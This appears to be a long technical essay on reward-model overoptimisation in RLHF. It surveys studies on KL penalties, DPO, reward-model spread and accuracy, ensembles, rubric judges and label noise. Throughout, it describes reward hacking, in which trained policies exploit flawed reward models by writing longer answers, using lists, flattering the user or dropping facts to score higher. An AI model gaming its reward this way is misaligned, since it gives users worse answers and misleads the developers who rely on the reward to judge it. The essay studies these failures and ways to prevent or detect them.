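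The table shows the best policy under KL penalties of different strengths. A lower penalty coefficient means stronger optimisation.

| Penalty coefficient | KL divergence (nats) | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 0 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 0.05 | 0.47 | 89% | 5% | 5% | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| 0.005 | 2.30 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.63 | 0.55 |
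| approaching 0 | 3.91 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

At first, training mostly replaces B with A, and quality rises. Once B is almost gone, the only way to raise the reward is to replace A with C. This raises the reward by just 0.03, while quality falls by more than half.

This reward model would score very well on an ordinary test. It correctly ranks 92% of pairs of different answers from the starting model, because nearly all of those pairs compare A with B. The answer it misjudges hardly ever appears until training makes it common.

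Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in their experiments to the extremal effect. They suggest that a reward model might learn from its training pairs that longer answers are better, and keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. They had seen optimised policies write very long answers when short ones would have been better. They did not expect adversarial effects, because their GPT-3-era models were too weak to manipulate a reward model, and they warned that their scaling laws may break down for models that can. This warning matters more for today's far more capable models.

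### The KL penalty as a form of early stopping

In the three-answer example, the KL penalty determines which row of the table training ends on, but it does not improve the quality in any row. Gao and colleagues found much the same when they trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a reward model of the same size, using penalties of different strengths. With a strong enough penalty, the KL divergence levelled off during training. But at any given KL divergence, the gold reward was about the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty's effect was like stopping the run early.

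The penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy reward at the same KL divergence, but the gold reward did not rise with it, so the gap between the two scores grew.

The researchers warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training. They had mostly used PPO's defaults and saw some evidence that changing them might matter. PPO's built-in restraint on each update also seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty, and they did not know why. Their finding therefore does not prove that KL penalties never improve the trade-off.

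If the result holds more widely, it weakens the link between run length and damage. Under a strong penalty, a policy may move about as far from its reference model as it ever will early in training, and thousands of further steps may add little pressure. A production run with a strong penalty could therefore end up closer to its reference model than a much shorter demonstration with a weak penalty.

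### The same curve without a separate reward model

DPO, which Ai2 used for *Olmo 3*, has no separate reward model to exploit. It raises the probability of the preferred answer in each pair relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the reference model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether quality still rises and then falls. The researchers trained models of 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They tested each method at seven strengths of the KL constraint, then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

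With all three methods, quality rose and then fell. Under looser constraints, the 6.9-billion-parameter models often did best after training on only a quarter of the data, and got worse as they trained on the rest. This fits Ai2's observation that stopping DPO early matters for good results. The 1-billion-parameter model started to overoptimise almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

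The formula d(α − β log d) also fitted these win rates well, with about half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. A quadratic curve in d, the shape of the best-of-n law, fitted about equally well, so the evidence that win rates rise and then fall is stronger than the evidence for any one formula.

Rafailov and colleagues explain the decline by noting that preference pairs don't fully determine the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. One labeller prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody has judged the third. The DPO loss is lowest when the probabilities of the first two answers have changed by the same factor from the reference model, but it does not determine their total probability. A policy that nearly always gives the third answer can therefore have the same loss as one that splits its answers evenly between the first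 two. In a small artificial task, all three methods moved substantial probability from sequences in the data to sequences absent from it.

Any method that learns from a limited set of comparisons has to extrapolate to answers that nobody compared, so quality can decline even without PPO or a poor separate reward model.

### Do people see the same decline?

Both studies used a language model to judge quality, so the decline may reflect the judge's quirks. The gold model's scores on the riddle give some reason to doubt its judgment. The best of 30,000 answers described a pothole as a "structural vulnerability" that lets in water and damages passing vehicles. The gold model scored this answer at 0.55, above the 0.48 it had given the correct answer, a sponge.

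In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI researchers trained summarising policies against one reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths, and asked labellers to compare the results with reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but as optimisation increased, labellers' preference for them fell further below the reward model's predictions. Among the most heavily optimised policies, one of which had a KL divergence of 250 nats from its starting point, the reward model's scores eventually became negatively correlated with human preferences, which independent noise would not cause.

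The same researchers also optimised ROUGE, a simple measure of word overlap with a reference summary. Human ratings peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with any of the learned reward models. A demonstration with a similarly crude reward may therefore exaggerate how soon further training starts to make answers worse.

*AlpacaFarm* (2023) ran a second test with people, this time on general instructions. It collected preferences from 16 crowdworkers, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on those preferences, and had people judge the results. It used PPO, best-of-n and expert iteration, which fine-tunes a model on its own best-of-n answers. As optimisation increased, people's preference for the answers rose and then fell.

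The researchers repeated the experiment with simulated labellers. A varied group of 13, with some random errors added, reproduced the decline. A single GPT-4 labeller did not, even though it agreed with the human majority slightly more often than another person would. Its judgements were much more consistent than people's, and the researchers suspect that inconsistent labels had produced worse reward models. An experiment with one very consistent AI labeller can therefore make further training look safe when it is not.

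This weakens the objection to Gao and colleagues. Their gold model labelled every pair with perfect consistency, so their proxies had cleaner data than people would provide. The gold and proxy models were also closely related and may have missed the same flaws. Gao and colleagues also note that their set-up leaves out cases where people choose an answer that only appears to be what they want. All three differences would tend to hide some overoptimisation. The human tests support the general rise and fall, but they do not confirm the fitted coefficients or the position of the peak.

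### Preventing the decline or catching it in time

One remedy is to keep retraining the reward model on new comparisons, as Ziegler and colleagues did. Gao and colleagues used their law to calculate the effect of covering the same distance d in k equal rounds, each with a fresh reward model. The gold reward would be βd log k higher than with a single round. In the invented reinforcement-learning example, two rounds would add 0.70 to a gain of 1.01. This calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add up, but the researchers tested neither assumption. Fresh reward models would also not reduce the loss from ordinary noise. Still, a demonstration with one frozen reward model leaves out a protection that production developers can use.

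Other remedies try to make the reward model harder to exploit without new human labels. An early example, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), scores each answer with several reward models and can lower the reward when they disagree. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the internal values the policy computes while processing an answer. After each round of training, they updated a small part of the reward model to keep up with the policy.

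This raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained with GRPO from 32.6% to 39.4%. The length-corrected win rate rose from 29.5% to 35.6%, so longer answers do not explain the gain. The updated reward model also ranked 78.6% of test pairs correctly, compared with 72.3% for the original. But the new training pairs consist of the answers that the reward model itself scored highest and lowest, so the procedure could reinforce a mistake if the model is confidently wrong about an answer. The final win rates also do not show whether the decline has gone away or only comes later.

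Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, tried to forecast the curve before any optimisation. They showed mathematically that, for light optimisation, the gain in quality is approximately

A × √KL + B × KL,

which has the same form as the best-of-n law. A is √2 times the correlation between proxy and quality, multiplied by the standard deviation of quality. B describes how the curve starts to bend, and a negative B means that the gains are slowing. Both can be estimated from a few hundred items that several people have rated.

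On one set of rated summaries, the average gain at 0.10 nats was 0.215, and the forecast was off by 0.017 on average. This is very little optimisation, since even choosing the better of two answers typically takes about 0.19 nats. A model the researchers trained with DPO achieved only about half of the ideal gain, as judged by a second reward model. Developers can use the method to help decide whether a proxy is worth optimising at all, but not to find the peak of a full RLHF run.

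The usual training charts are not much help in detecting when further training is making answers worse. *EvalStop* (2026), which concerns computing platforms that run many RLHF jobs, compared several rules for stopping. Ending a job when its training loss levelled off caught only 38.3% of the runs that were hacking their reward and also stopped 24.7% of the healthy ones, because the loss levels off at a similar point in both. Stopping every job at a fixed fraction of its planned length saved the most computing time but cut short 64.5% of the healthy runs. For DPO, Rafailov and colleagues found that neither the training loss nor the accuracy with which a model ranked preference pairs usefully indicated its win rate. A developer who wants to know when to stop has to keep judging the model's answers by some standard other than the reward.

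## What makes a reward model good enough to train against

The second premise in the case against small demonstrations is that production reward models are much better. "Better" usually means more accurate, so that the reward model more often picks the preferred answer in pairs kept out of its training. But a reward model needs at least four properties, and they do not always go together:

- accuracy on held-out pairs;
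- spread, meaning clearly different scores for the different answers the policy gives;
- robustness to answers unlike those in its training data;
- freedom from shortcuts, such as rewarding length, lists or agreement with the user.

Accuracy figures measure only the first property, and they are hard to compare. Rane and colleagues' small reward model picked the preferred answer in 60 to 61% of pairs, while NVIDIA's 72-billion-parameter model for *Nemotron-Cascade* scored 95% on a different test, *RewardBench* (2024). That benchmark pairs a chosen answer with a rejected one in chat, reasoning and safety, and some rejected answers contain a definite error, such as a bug in a program. Everyday preference data also includes pairs on which people disagree. On one such set of conversations, the largest reward model in a 2023 Google study reached only 71.5%. Some of the gap between 60% and 95% may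 therefore be due to differences between the tests.

### Perfect ranking with a weak signal

The further an answer scores above the average for its prompt, the more likely reinforcement learning makes it. If every answer gets almost the same score, the policy has little to learn from, even when the scores rank the answers correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* and then tested it.

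In an invented example of this effect, a policy gives three answers to a prompt and almost never writes a fourth, which is gibberish. Two reward models score all four answers as follows.

| Answer | Share of the policy's answers | True quality | Flat reward model | Spread-out reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, right and clear | 20% | 1.0 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| B, right but vague | 40% | 0.6 | 0.81 | 0.00 |
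| C, mostly wrong | 40% | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| D, gibberish | about 0% | −1.0 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

The flat model ranks all six possible pairs correctly. The spread-out model puts B below C, so it gets only five right.

In the simplest kind of policy, each answer has its own adjustable number that determines its probability. One training step changes that number by the answer's current probability times the difference between its score and the average score. With the flat model, the average is 0.808, so A's number rises by 0.2 × (0.82 − 0.808) = 0.0024. With the spread-out model, the average is 0.26, so A's number rises by 0.2 × (0.90 − 0.26) = 0.128, which is 53 times as much. After one step, A's share goes from 20% to 20.06% with the flat model and to 23.2% with the spread-out model. Average true quality starts at 0.52 and rises by 0.0007 with the flat model and by 0.013 with the spread-out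 model, about twenty times as much, even though the spread-out model is less accurate.

Multiplying the flat model's scores by fifty would help on this prompt, but it would also widen the gaps on prompts where the answers are already far apart. A KL penalty makes the flat scores more of a problem. With β at 0.2, the best possible policy under the flat model gives answer A only 21% of the time, however long the run, compared with 92% under the spread-out model. GRPO rescales the scores for each prompt separately, but that also magnifies noise in very small differences. Huang and colleagues found that scores within a group often become nearly identical late in training, as the policy's answers grow more alike.

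Razin and colleagues measure spread by the variance of the scores over the policy's own answers, which is the average squared distance from the mean. In the example, it is about 0.00006 for the flat model and 0.11 for the other. They proved that the time needed for a fixed improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes this minimum time ten times longer. For the simple kind of policy in the example, they also proved that training against a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training against an almost entirely inaccurate one is fast if that model singles out one good answer. The proofs assume exact gradients and very small steps, unlike real training.

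The same argument implies that no reward model is best for every policy. A reward model that clearly separates a weak model's answers may give nearly equal scores to all of a stronger model's answers.

### Testing spread against accuracy

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, against seven rewards. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the "true" reward in place of human preferences. Five of the rewards were reward models trained on ArmoRM's labels for different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from a public dataset. The sixth was ArmoRM with its scores compressed into a narrower range without changing their order, and the seventh was ArmoRM itself. The researchers put all the scores on a common scale.

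| Reward | Score variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Three quarters policy, one quarter dataset | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Trained on the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward improved the policy more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one of the imperfect reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. The negative correlation is largely due to the squeezed reward, which the researchers built to be accurate but to improve the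 policy slowly. A simple average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

Accuracy mattered more as training went on. With the imperfect reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and in some cases could fall. Policies trained with more accurate models also tended to reach a given true reward at a lower KL divergence. In a second experiment with four public reward models, high variance was not enough either. The least accurate model had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own score, but not the largest rise in the true reward.

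The spread of a reward model's scores therefore mostly affects how fast a policy changes, while its accuracy affects how much of the change is an improvement. Crude rewards can have a wide spread. In the film-review tutorial, continuations of the same opening could score six points apart, which helps explain why such a short run had a visible effect. A far more accurate production reward model could still change its policy more slowly if its scores were less spread out.

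Preference labels do little to determine the spread of a reward model's scores. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that Bradley-Terry training captures which answer people prefer but not by how much. If people always choose the same answer in a pair, widening the gap between the two answers' scores always lowers the loss, whether the preferred answer is slightly or vastly better.

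### What benchmark scores predict

Developers choose reward models largely by their benchmark scores, but these scores only weakly predict how good the resulting policy will be. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF. NVIDIA found that low-scoring reward models usually led to poor policies, but the highest-scoring one did not reliably lead to the best policy.

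*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a harder test of reward models and checks how well it predicts results. The test has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots. In most of the test, the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench.

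One part of the test does measure spread. It uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and checks that the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right ones. A reward model that scored "red" far above "green" would teach the policy a pointless preference.

Malik and colleagues first tested 113 reward models with best-of-n sampling. Each reward model chose among 16 answers from the same model on mathematics, coding, factual questions and other tasks. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated with the results at 0.87. This fits the theory, because best-of-n depends only on how the reward model ranks the answers, and Razin and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it.

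They then ran PPO with 17 reward models on Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fine-tuned open model that averaged 54.1 on nine tests. DPO on the same preference data had raised that average to 60.3. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced about equally good policies, which roughly matched DPO, and the best did slightly better. Below 49.8, reward models with lower scores tended to produce worse policies.

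Results fell sharply when the reward model came from a different line of models than the policy, or was trained on different prompts than those used in PPO. Because of this mismatch, some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly helped, and weakening the KL penalty did not fix the problem. The mismatch may have reduced the spread of the reward model's scores or their accuracy on the policy's own answers, but the experiment does not show which. Malik and colleagues advise developers to use a top reward model's recipe on their own model instead of downloading that reward model.

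For premise 2, this suggests that a modest but well-matched reward model can be good enough for a short run. It is much weaker evidence about long runs, because Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each set of runs. If a policy improved for a while and then began to exploit its reward model, the table would show only the improvement.

### Answers the reward model has not seen

In *Helping or Herding?*, the Google study mentioned above, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) showed that held-out accuracy reveals little about how well a reward model judges unfamiliar answers. For each of three model sizes, they pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in their random starting point and the sample of text used for training. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

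The 25 reward models performed almost identically on held-out pairs. For the largest size, accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two reward models with different pretraining chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. Training a policy against one of them increased the disagreement, especially under a weak KL penalty. The preference data determined how the models scored familiar answers, but their scores for other answers depended partly on chance.

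Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculated how much such errors harm the best policy under a KL penalty. An error in the score changes an answer's probability exponentially, just as a real difference in quality does. At β = 0.2, overrating an answer by half a point makes it 12 times as common as an equally good answer that started out equally likely.

One way NVIDIA limited unfamiliar answers was to draw its RLHF prompts from the reward model's preference dataset, because prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data often made RLHF unstable or caused it to collapse. The company also removed mathematics and competitive programming prompts. In an early experiment, including mathematics had lowered the AIME 2025 score by 2%. A production run can therefore look more robust than a demonstration if its developers have limited it to prompts that the reward model handles well.

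### Shortcuts and the size of the reward model

*Nemotron-Cascade* provides the clearest support for premise 2. Answers grew longer under a small reward model, while their length stayed much steadier under a large one. NVIDIA trained reward models of 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters from one family of language models. They scored 92.0, 93.2, 93.6 and 95.2 on RewardBench, respectively. NVIDIA then used each to train the same policy, a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics and code.

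The policy trained with the 7-billion-parameter reward model scored much higher on ArenaHard without style correction than with it, so much of the apparent gain came from length and presentation. Training with the 72-billion-parameter reward model gave the best style-corrected score. It also gave about 3% higher accuracy on AIME 2025 than training with the smallest reward model, or roughly one more problem in thirty, although the RLHF prompts contained no mathematics. Code scores differed by less than 1%.

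The RewardBench scores differ by only about 3 points, but the largest model made about 40% fewer errors than the smallest. NVIDIA does not think this difference explains the results. It suggests that RewardBench is nearly saturated above 90 and that a reward model's susceptibility to particular shortcuts matters more. The smaller models' scores depended more on an answer's style than on its overall quality.

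These results are for one small policy, and a reward model does not have to be large to be good. The top model on RewardBench 2 in June 2025 had 8 billion parameters and scored 84.1, ahead of several with 70 billion. NVIDIA also tried starting from a 72-billion-parameter model that had already trained on about 15 million preference pairs. It learned faster at first but finished slightly behind the version without that earlier training.

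Accuracy tests can check for shortcuts directly. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, describes RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model's scores respond to small changes in content but not to changes in style. Developers can also remove a shortcut from the training data. In ordinary preference pairs, the better answer often comes from the stronger language model, so a reward model can learn to reward that model's polish. To reverse this pattern in some of its data, NVIDIA had a stronger model answer a slightly off-topic version of the prompt and a weaker model answer the real one, then marked the weaker model's answer as preferred. Asking strong models for subtly wrong answers did not work.

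Other researchers change how the reward model represents an answer. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, describe each answer by a small set of non-negative features, most of them zero, to make the reward model less able to rely on incidental ones such as length. They argue that fixes for one known bias generalise poorly, which may be too pessimistic. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, compared several defences on Llama-3.1-8B, including ODIN, which other researchers had designed to counter length bias. ODIN cut average answer length after PPO from 341 tokens to 192. In a separate test, it also reduced sycophancy, measured by whether the model keeps a correct answer when the user disagrees, from 67.6% to 48.4%, still well above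 the 34.1% measured before reinforcement learning.

### Combining several reward models

An ensemble usually takes the mean or median of several reward models' scores. If one model scores an odd phrase too highly and the others do not, the combined score stays moderate. Preference-trained scores have no fixed zero, so scores from different models are not directly comparable. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore had to add a term to the training loss that pulled the scores in each pair towards zero.

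In one experiment, researchers used either a single reward model or an ensemble of five to choose the best of several summaries. A larger reward model then compared each chosen summary with one from the original policy. Summaries chosen by a single reward model won 85.3% of these comparisons on average. The win rate was 87.3% for ensembles whose models differed only in fine-tuning and 90% for those whose models were pretrained separately. Reinforcement learning with the separately pretrained ensembles was also the least likely to raise the reward while lowering the true score.

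Reward model ensembles did not stop reward hacking. With an ensemble trained for helpfulness, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and rejected answers in the data. Summaries doubled in length. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and dropped numbers, since a vague statement is harder to get wrong. Every member of each ensemble rewarded these habits. Members tend to disagree about borderline answers that resemble their training data, but they can all make the same mistake about answers very different from it.

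Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that as an ensemble of reward models grows, the policy trained against it approaches the one that the models' average would produce, at a rate of one over the square root of their number. Quadrupling the number of reward models therefore roughly halves the effect of independent errors. Adding more does not remove an error that they all share, because that error is part of the average.

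Beigi and colleagues found a similar partial effect. An ensemble of reward models reduced sycophancy after PPO from 67.6% to 49.8%, compared with 34.1% before reinforcement learning. In the summarising task, it reduced average answer length from 341 tokens to 219, compared with 142 before reinforcement learning. The model's helpfulness score fell from 79.2 to 66.9. An ordinary KL penalty with one reward model reduced sycophancy nearly as much, to 53.8%, with a higher helpfulness score of 70.1.

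Ensembles also multiply the compute needed for scoring, and pretraining each member separately takes a lot of compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists versions that need less, such as several scoring layers on one shared model or a single model made by averaging the weights of several. These designs share more of their parts, though, and Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that this leads to shared mistakes.

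### Reasoning before scoring and written rubrics

A standard reward model reads an answer once and outputs a number. A language model can instead act as a judge, writing out its reasoning before it gives a rating or chooses a winner. That should help when checking an answer takes several steps. On RewardBench 2's mathematics questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89.8 as a judge, against 77.6 for the best standard reward model. But it scored 80.5 at telling on-topic answers from subtly off-topic ones, where the standard model scored 98.4, and its overall score was also lower, at 79.5 against 84.1.

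Those models are from 2025, and newer judges are probably better. The comparison also covers only accuracy. If a judge rates answers from 1 to 10 and gives all four answers in a group an 8, GRPO learns nothing from that group, even if the ratings are well reasoned. Judges are also slower because they write text for each answer they score.

Starting from a reasoning model does not give the same benefit if it still has to output a number directly. When NVIDIA built a standard reward model on Qwen3-14B in its reasoning mode, it scored 46.4 on RewardBench, worse than guessing on pairs. With the reasoning mode off, it scored 91.7, still below the 93.2 of an older model of the same size without a reasoning mode. NVIDIA suspects that Qwen3's training focused on mathematics and code instead of general human preferences.

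A written rubric gives the judge a list of criteria. For the question about South Africa's president, a rubric might give five points for naming the current one, two for noting that the answer can change, and none for length. The total has a plain meaning, unlike a Bradley-Terry score. Monteiro Paes and colleagues note that the size of a rubric score can be informative, not just how it ranks the answers.

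A rubric-based judge can make mistakes because the rubric omits something important or because the judge applies it badly. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) tested such judges on RewardBench 2 and sorted their failures by type. One category covers failures that the rubric did not cause, so a better rubric would not fix every error.

Poor answers can also meet explicit criteria. NVIDIA saw this with automatic checks on whether answers followed instructions, which are similar to rubrics but simpler. If a prompt asked for a summary of fewer than 300 words, a bad summary under that length earned full marks. Training on these checks alone made the policy's answers worse by human-preference measures. The opposite problem had appeared earlier, in RLHF. Training against the preference reward model lowered one 8-billion-parameter model's score for following exact instructions by 20.7 points, partly because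 what people generally like can conflict with a strict constraint. NVIDIA suggested that a large reward model that writes out its judgement might handle both problems, but left that for later work.

For its dedicated reasoning models, it combined the two signals. An answer that broke the instruction got 0. One that followed it got

1 + σ(z),

where z is the preference score after subtracting the group's average and dividing by its spread. Every answer that follows the instruction therefore scores between 1 and 2, and among those answers, the ones the preference model rates higher earn more.

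### Retraining on the policy's fresh answers

Developers can also retrain the reward model on new comparisons of the policy's own answers, as Ziegler and colleagues did. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, replacing all the dataset's answers with the policy's own doubled the score variance and raised accuracy on the policy's answers from 58.7% to 66.0%. Accuracy on the dataset's answers fell from 76.2% to 63.0%, so a benchmark built from such answers would have favoured the wrong reward model. Reward models that were accurate on the dataset's answers but not on the policy's trained the policy poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

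Keeping some of the old data is a useful precaution because the policy's answers will keep changing after the new pairs are collected. With a quarter of the prompts still using dataset answers, accuracy on the policy's answers was almost unchanged at 65.6%, while accuracy on the dataset recovered to 73.2%.

Beigi and colleagues trained a separate policy to look for weaknesses in the reward model. They added the answers it found to the preference data, retrained the reward model and ran RLHF again. Sycophancy fell to 43.1% and average summary length to 184 tokens, both better than with an ensemble. But the retraining covered only the weaknesses the search had found, and sycophancy was still 9 percentage points above its level before reinforcement learning.

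Fresh answers also have to be labeled. Razin and colleagues could get labels instantly from ArmoRM, whereas a developer has to pay people or rely on another model. Huang and colleagues updated only a small part of their reward model because, they say, fully retraining it in every round takes too much computing power.

### Reward signals in published recipes

Developers' accounts from 2025 and 2026 show that production assistants rarely learn from a single reward model. DeepSeek, Ai2 and OpenAI all combine several signals in the recipes described above.

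For general helpfulness, NVIDIA trained its 72-billion-parameter reward model on 82,000 preference pairs, 46,000 of them from public datasets with human annotations. The model scored only the final answer, not the reasoning before it. If the reasoning never finished, the model received the whole unfinished text and usually gave it a low score. An answer that mixed other languages into a reply to an English prompt got a score 10 below the lowest in the batch. NVIDIA used rules to check the mathematics and tests to check the competition programs. For repairs to real software, another language model judged whether the proposed change did the same thing as a human programmer's fix, and NVIDIA used that model's probability of answering "yes" as the reward.

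In this recipe, NVIDIA relied on the preference reward model alone only for prompts that had no more reliable check. A demonstration that trains a small model on open-ended questions is therefore more comparable to that one stage than to NVIDIA's whole training. The stage used a much better reward model than the demonstration would, but it also gave NVIDIA the fewest other ways to notice that the reward was wrong.

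## How the amount and quality of preference data limit the result

Ziegler and colleagues trained their reward model on 5,000 human comparisons. DeepSeek and NVIDIA trained their helpfulness models on well over ten times as many pairs, and Meta collected more than 1.4 million for the open chat models in *Llama 2* (2023). Production reward models are thus usually trained on far more data than those in small demonstrations. But the benefit of extra comparisons falls quickly, and a larger set with poor labels may be no better.

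### A scaling law for the number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues' laws relate gold reward to KL divergence, but they found no equally clean formula for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a limit of K nats of KL divergence, the largest attainable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

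√min(log M, K),

where min means the smaller of the two. If the comparisons are the scarcer resource, pushing the policy further does not help. If the policy has to stay close to its starting point, more comparisons do not help.

The formula treats RLHF as picking the best of many random draws. If the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve, the best of 100 random answers is about 2.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of 10,000 is about 3.9 above. For large numbers of draws, this lead grows as the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws.

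A developer has to infer quality from comparisons, some of which are wrong. Comparing every pair among m answers takes m(m − 1)/2 comparisons, so 10,000 comparisons can rank about 141 answers and a million can rank about 1,414. Because each answer appears in many comparisons, random errors can average out.

Aouad and colleagues use two separate limits to prove that no method can do much better. Let σ be the standard deviation of quality, and p the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt.

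1. A policy that ignores quality gets average answers. For any positive number t, moving K nats away from it raises average quality by at most K/t + tσ²/2. Setting t to √(2K)/σ makes this bound as tight as possible, at σ√(2K).
2. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and reveal nothing about the rest. About 2pM of those answers suit a given prompt. Even a policy that always chose the best of them would gain at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

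Both limits apply at once, so the smaller one is the effective limit. They hold whether or not the labels are noisy, and however the developer trains the reward model. Aouad and colleagues construct a set of comparisons that comes within a factor of about √2 of the limit when M and K are large.

They advise letting K grow in step with log M. A smaller K wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. Going from 10,000 to 1,000,000 comparisons raises log M from 9.2 to 13.8, which would justify raising K by about 4.6 nats. The square root of log M rises from 3.03 to 3.72, or about 22%, and raising it another 22% would take a billion comparisons. Meta's 1.4 million comparisons give a square root only 29% higher than Ziegler and colleagues' 5,000.

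The figure of 4.6 nats applies to a policy that uses its KL divergence as efficiently as possible. PPO needs far more divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so the figure is not suitable as a KL setting for a PPO run.

### Testing the law

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. It labelled pairs of answers that a 4-billion-parameter model had written to 1,000 prompts from Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The team then trained proxy reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. Finally, they tried best-of-n with many values of n and recorded the highest average gold reward each proxy reached.

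A curve of the form a + b√log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks for the smallest proxy and 97.0 to 98.9% for the larger ones. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in M explained 57.1%, and one in √M explained 80.3%. Results hardly changed when the researchers replaced best-of-n with reweighting the sampled answers as the best policy under a KL penalty would.

They repeated the test on the two smaller proxies with labels drawn at random from the Bradley-Terry formula, which changed 33.6% of the labels. The fits fell slightly, to between 94.7% and 96.3%. With these noisy labels, log M fit marginally better than √log M for the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, though the two were nearly indistinguishable at that size even without noise. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that returns diminish sharply, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

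The researchers selected among answers that a fixed model had already written, without using human labels or training a policy. They also used the gold model to find each peak, which a developer could not do. They increased M by adding prompts, with 300 pairs for each, so the smallest dataset covered 2 prompts and the largest 1,000. The curve therefore mixes the effect of more comparisons with that of more varied prompts.

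### Label noise

The quality of preference data has at least four parts:

- label noise, meaning labels that are mistakes even by the annotator's own standards;
- disagreement between annotators who have each judged carefully;
- the variety of the prompts;
- how closely the answers in the pairs match those the policy now writes.

In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of noise by randomly reversing labels in three public datasets. They trained 3-billion-parameter reward models on the altered data and tested them on RewardBench. They also tried a filter that trains two reward models side by side, each using only the pairs whose labels the other predicts most easily. The filter drops 20 to 30% of every batch. The table shows the percentage of test pairs ranked correctly.

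| Training data | Labels reversed | Ordinary training | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 0% | 66.5 | 77.6 |
| HH-RLHF | 40% | 64.4 | 74.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 0% | 71.8 | 74.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 40% | 66.5 | 72.1 |
| Skywork | 0% | 83.9 | 86.2 |
| Skywork | 20% | 69.4 | 78.8 |
| Skywork | 40% | 60.6 | 69.4 |

Skywork, the most carefully curated of the three datasets, lost the most. HH-RLHF, which Anthropic released in 2022, lost little on this test, but it gained 11 points from the filter even with its original labels, which suggests it already contained many unreliable pairs.

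Zhang, Jing and colleagues then found that a reward model trained on only the most consistently predictable half of HH-RLHF produced a better policy than one trained on all of it. GPT-4 preferred the first policy's answers to reference answers in 40.7% of helpfulness comparisons, against 32.0% for the second policy. In harmlessness comparisons, the figures were 64.3% and 40.3%.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found a milder effect when it replaced labels with random ones. RewardBench accuracy fell from 84.3% to 80.4% with a quarter of the labels randomised, and to 75.7% with half. The effect is milder partly because a random label is still right about half the time, so randomising half the labels reverses only about a quarter of the total.

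Extra labels can make up for random errors, but the number needed rises steeply with the error rate. A majority of three labels is right 90% of the time if each label is wrong 20% of the time, but only 65% of the time if each is wrong 40% of the time.

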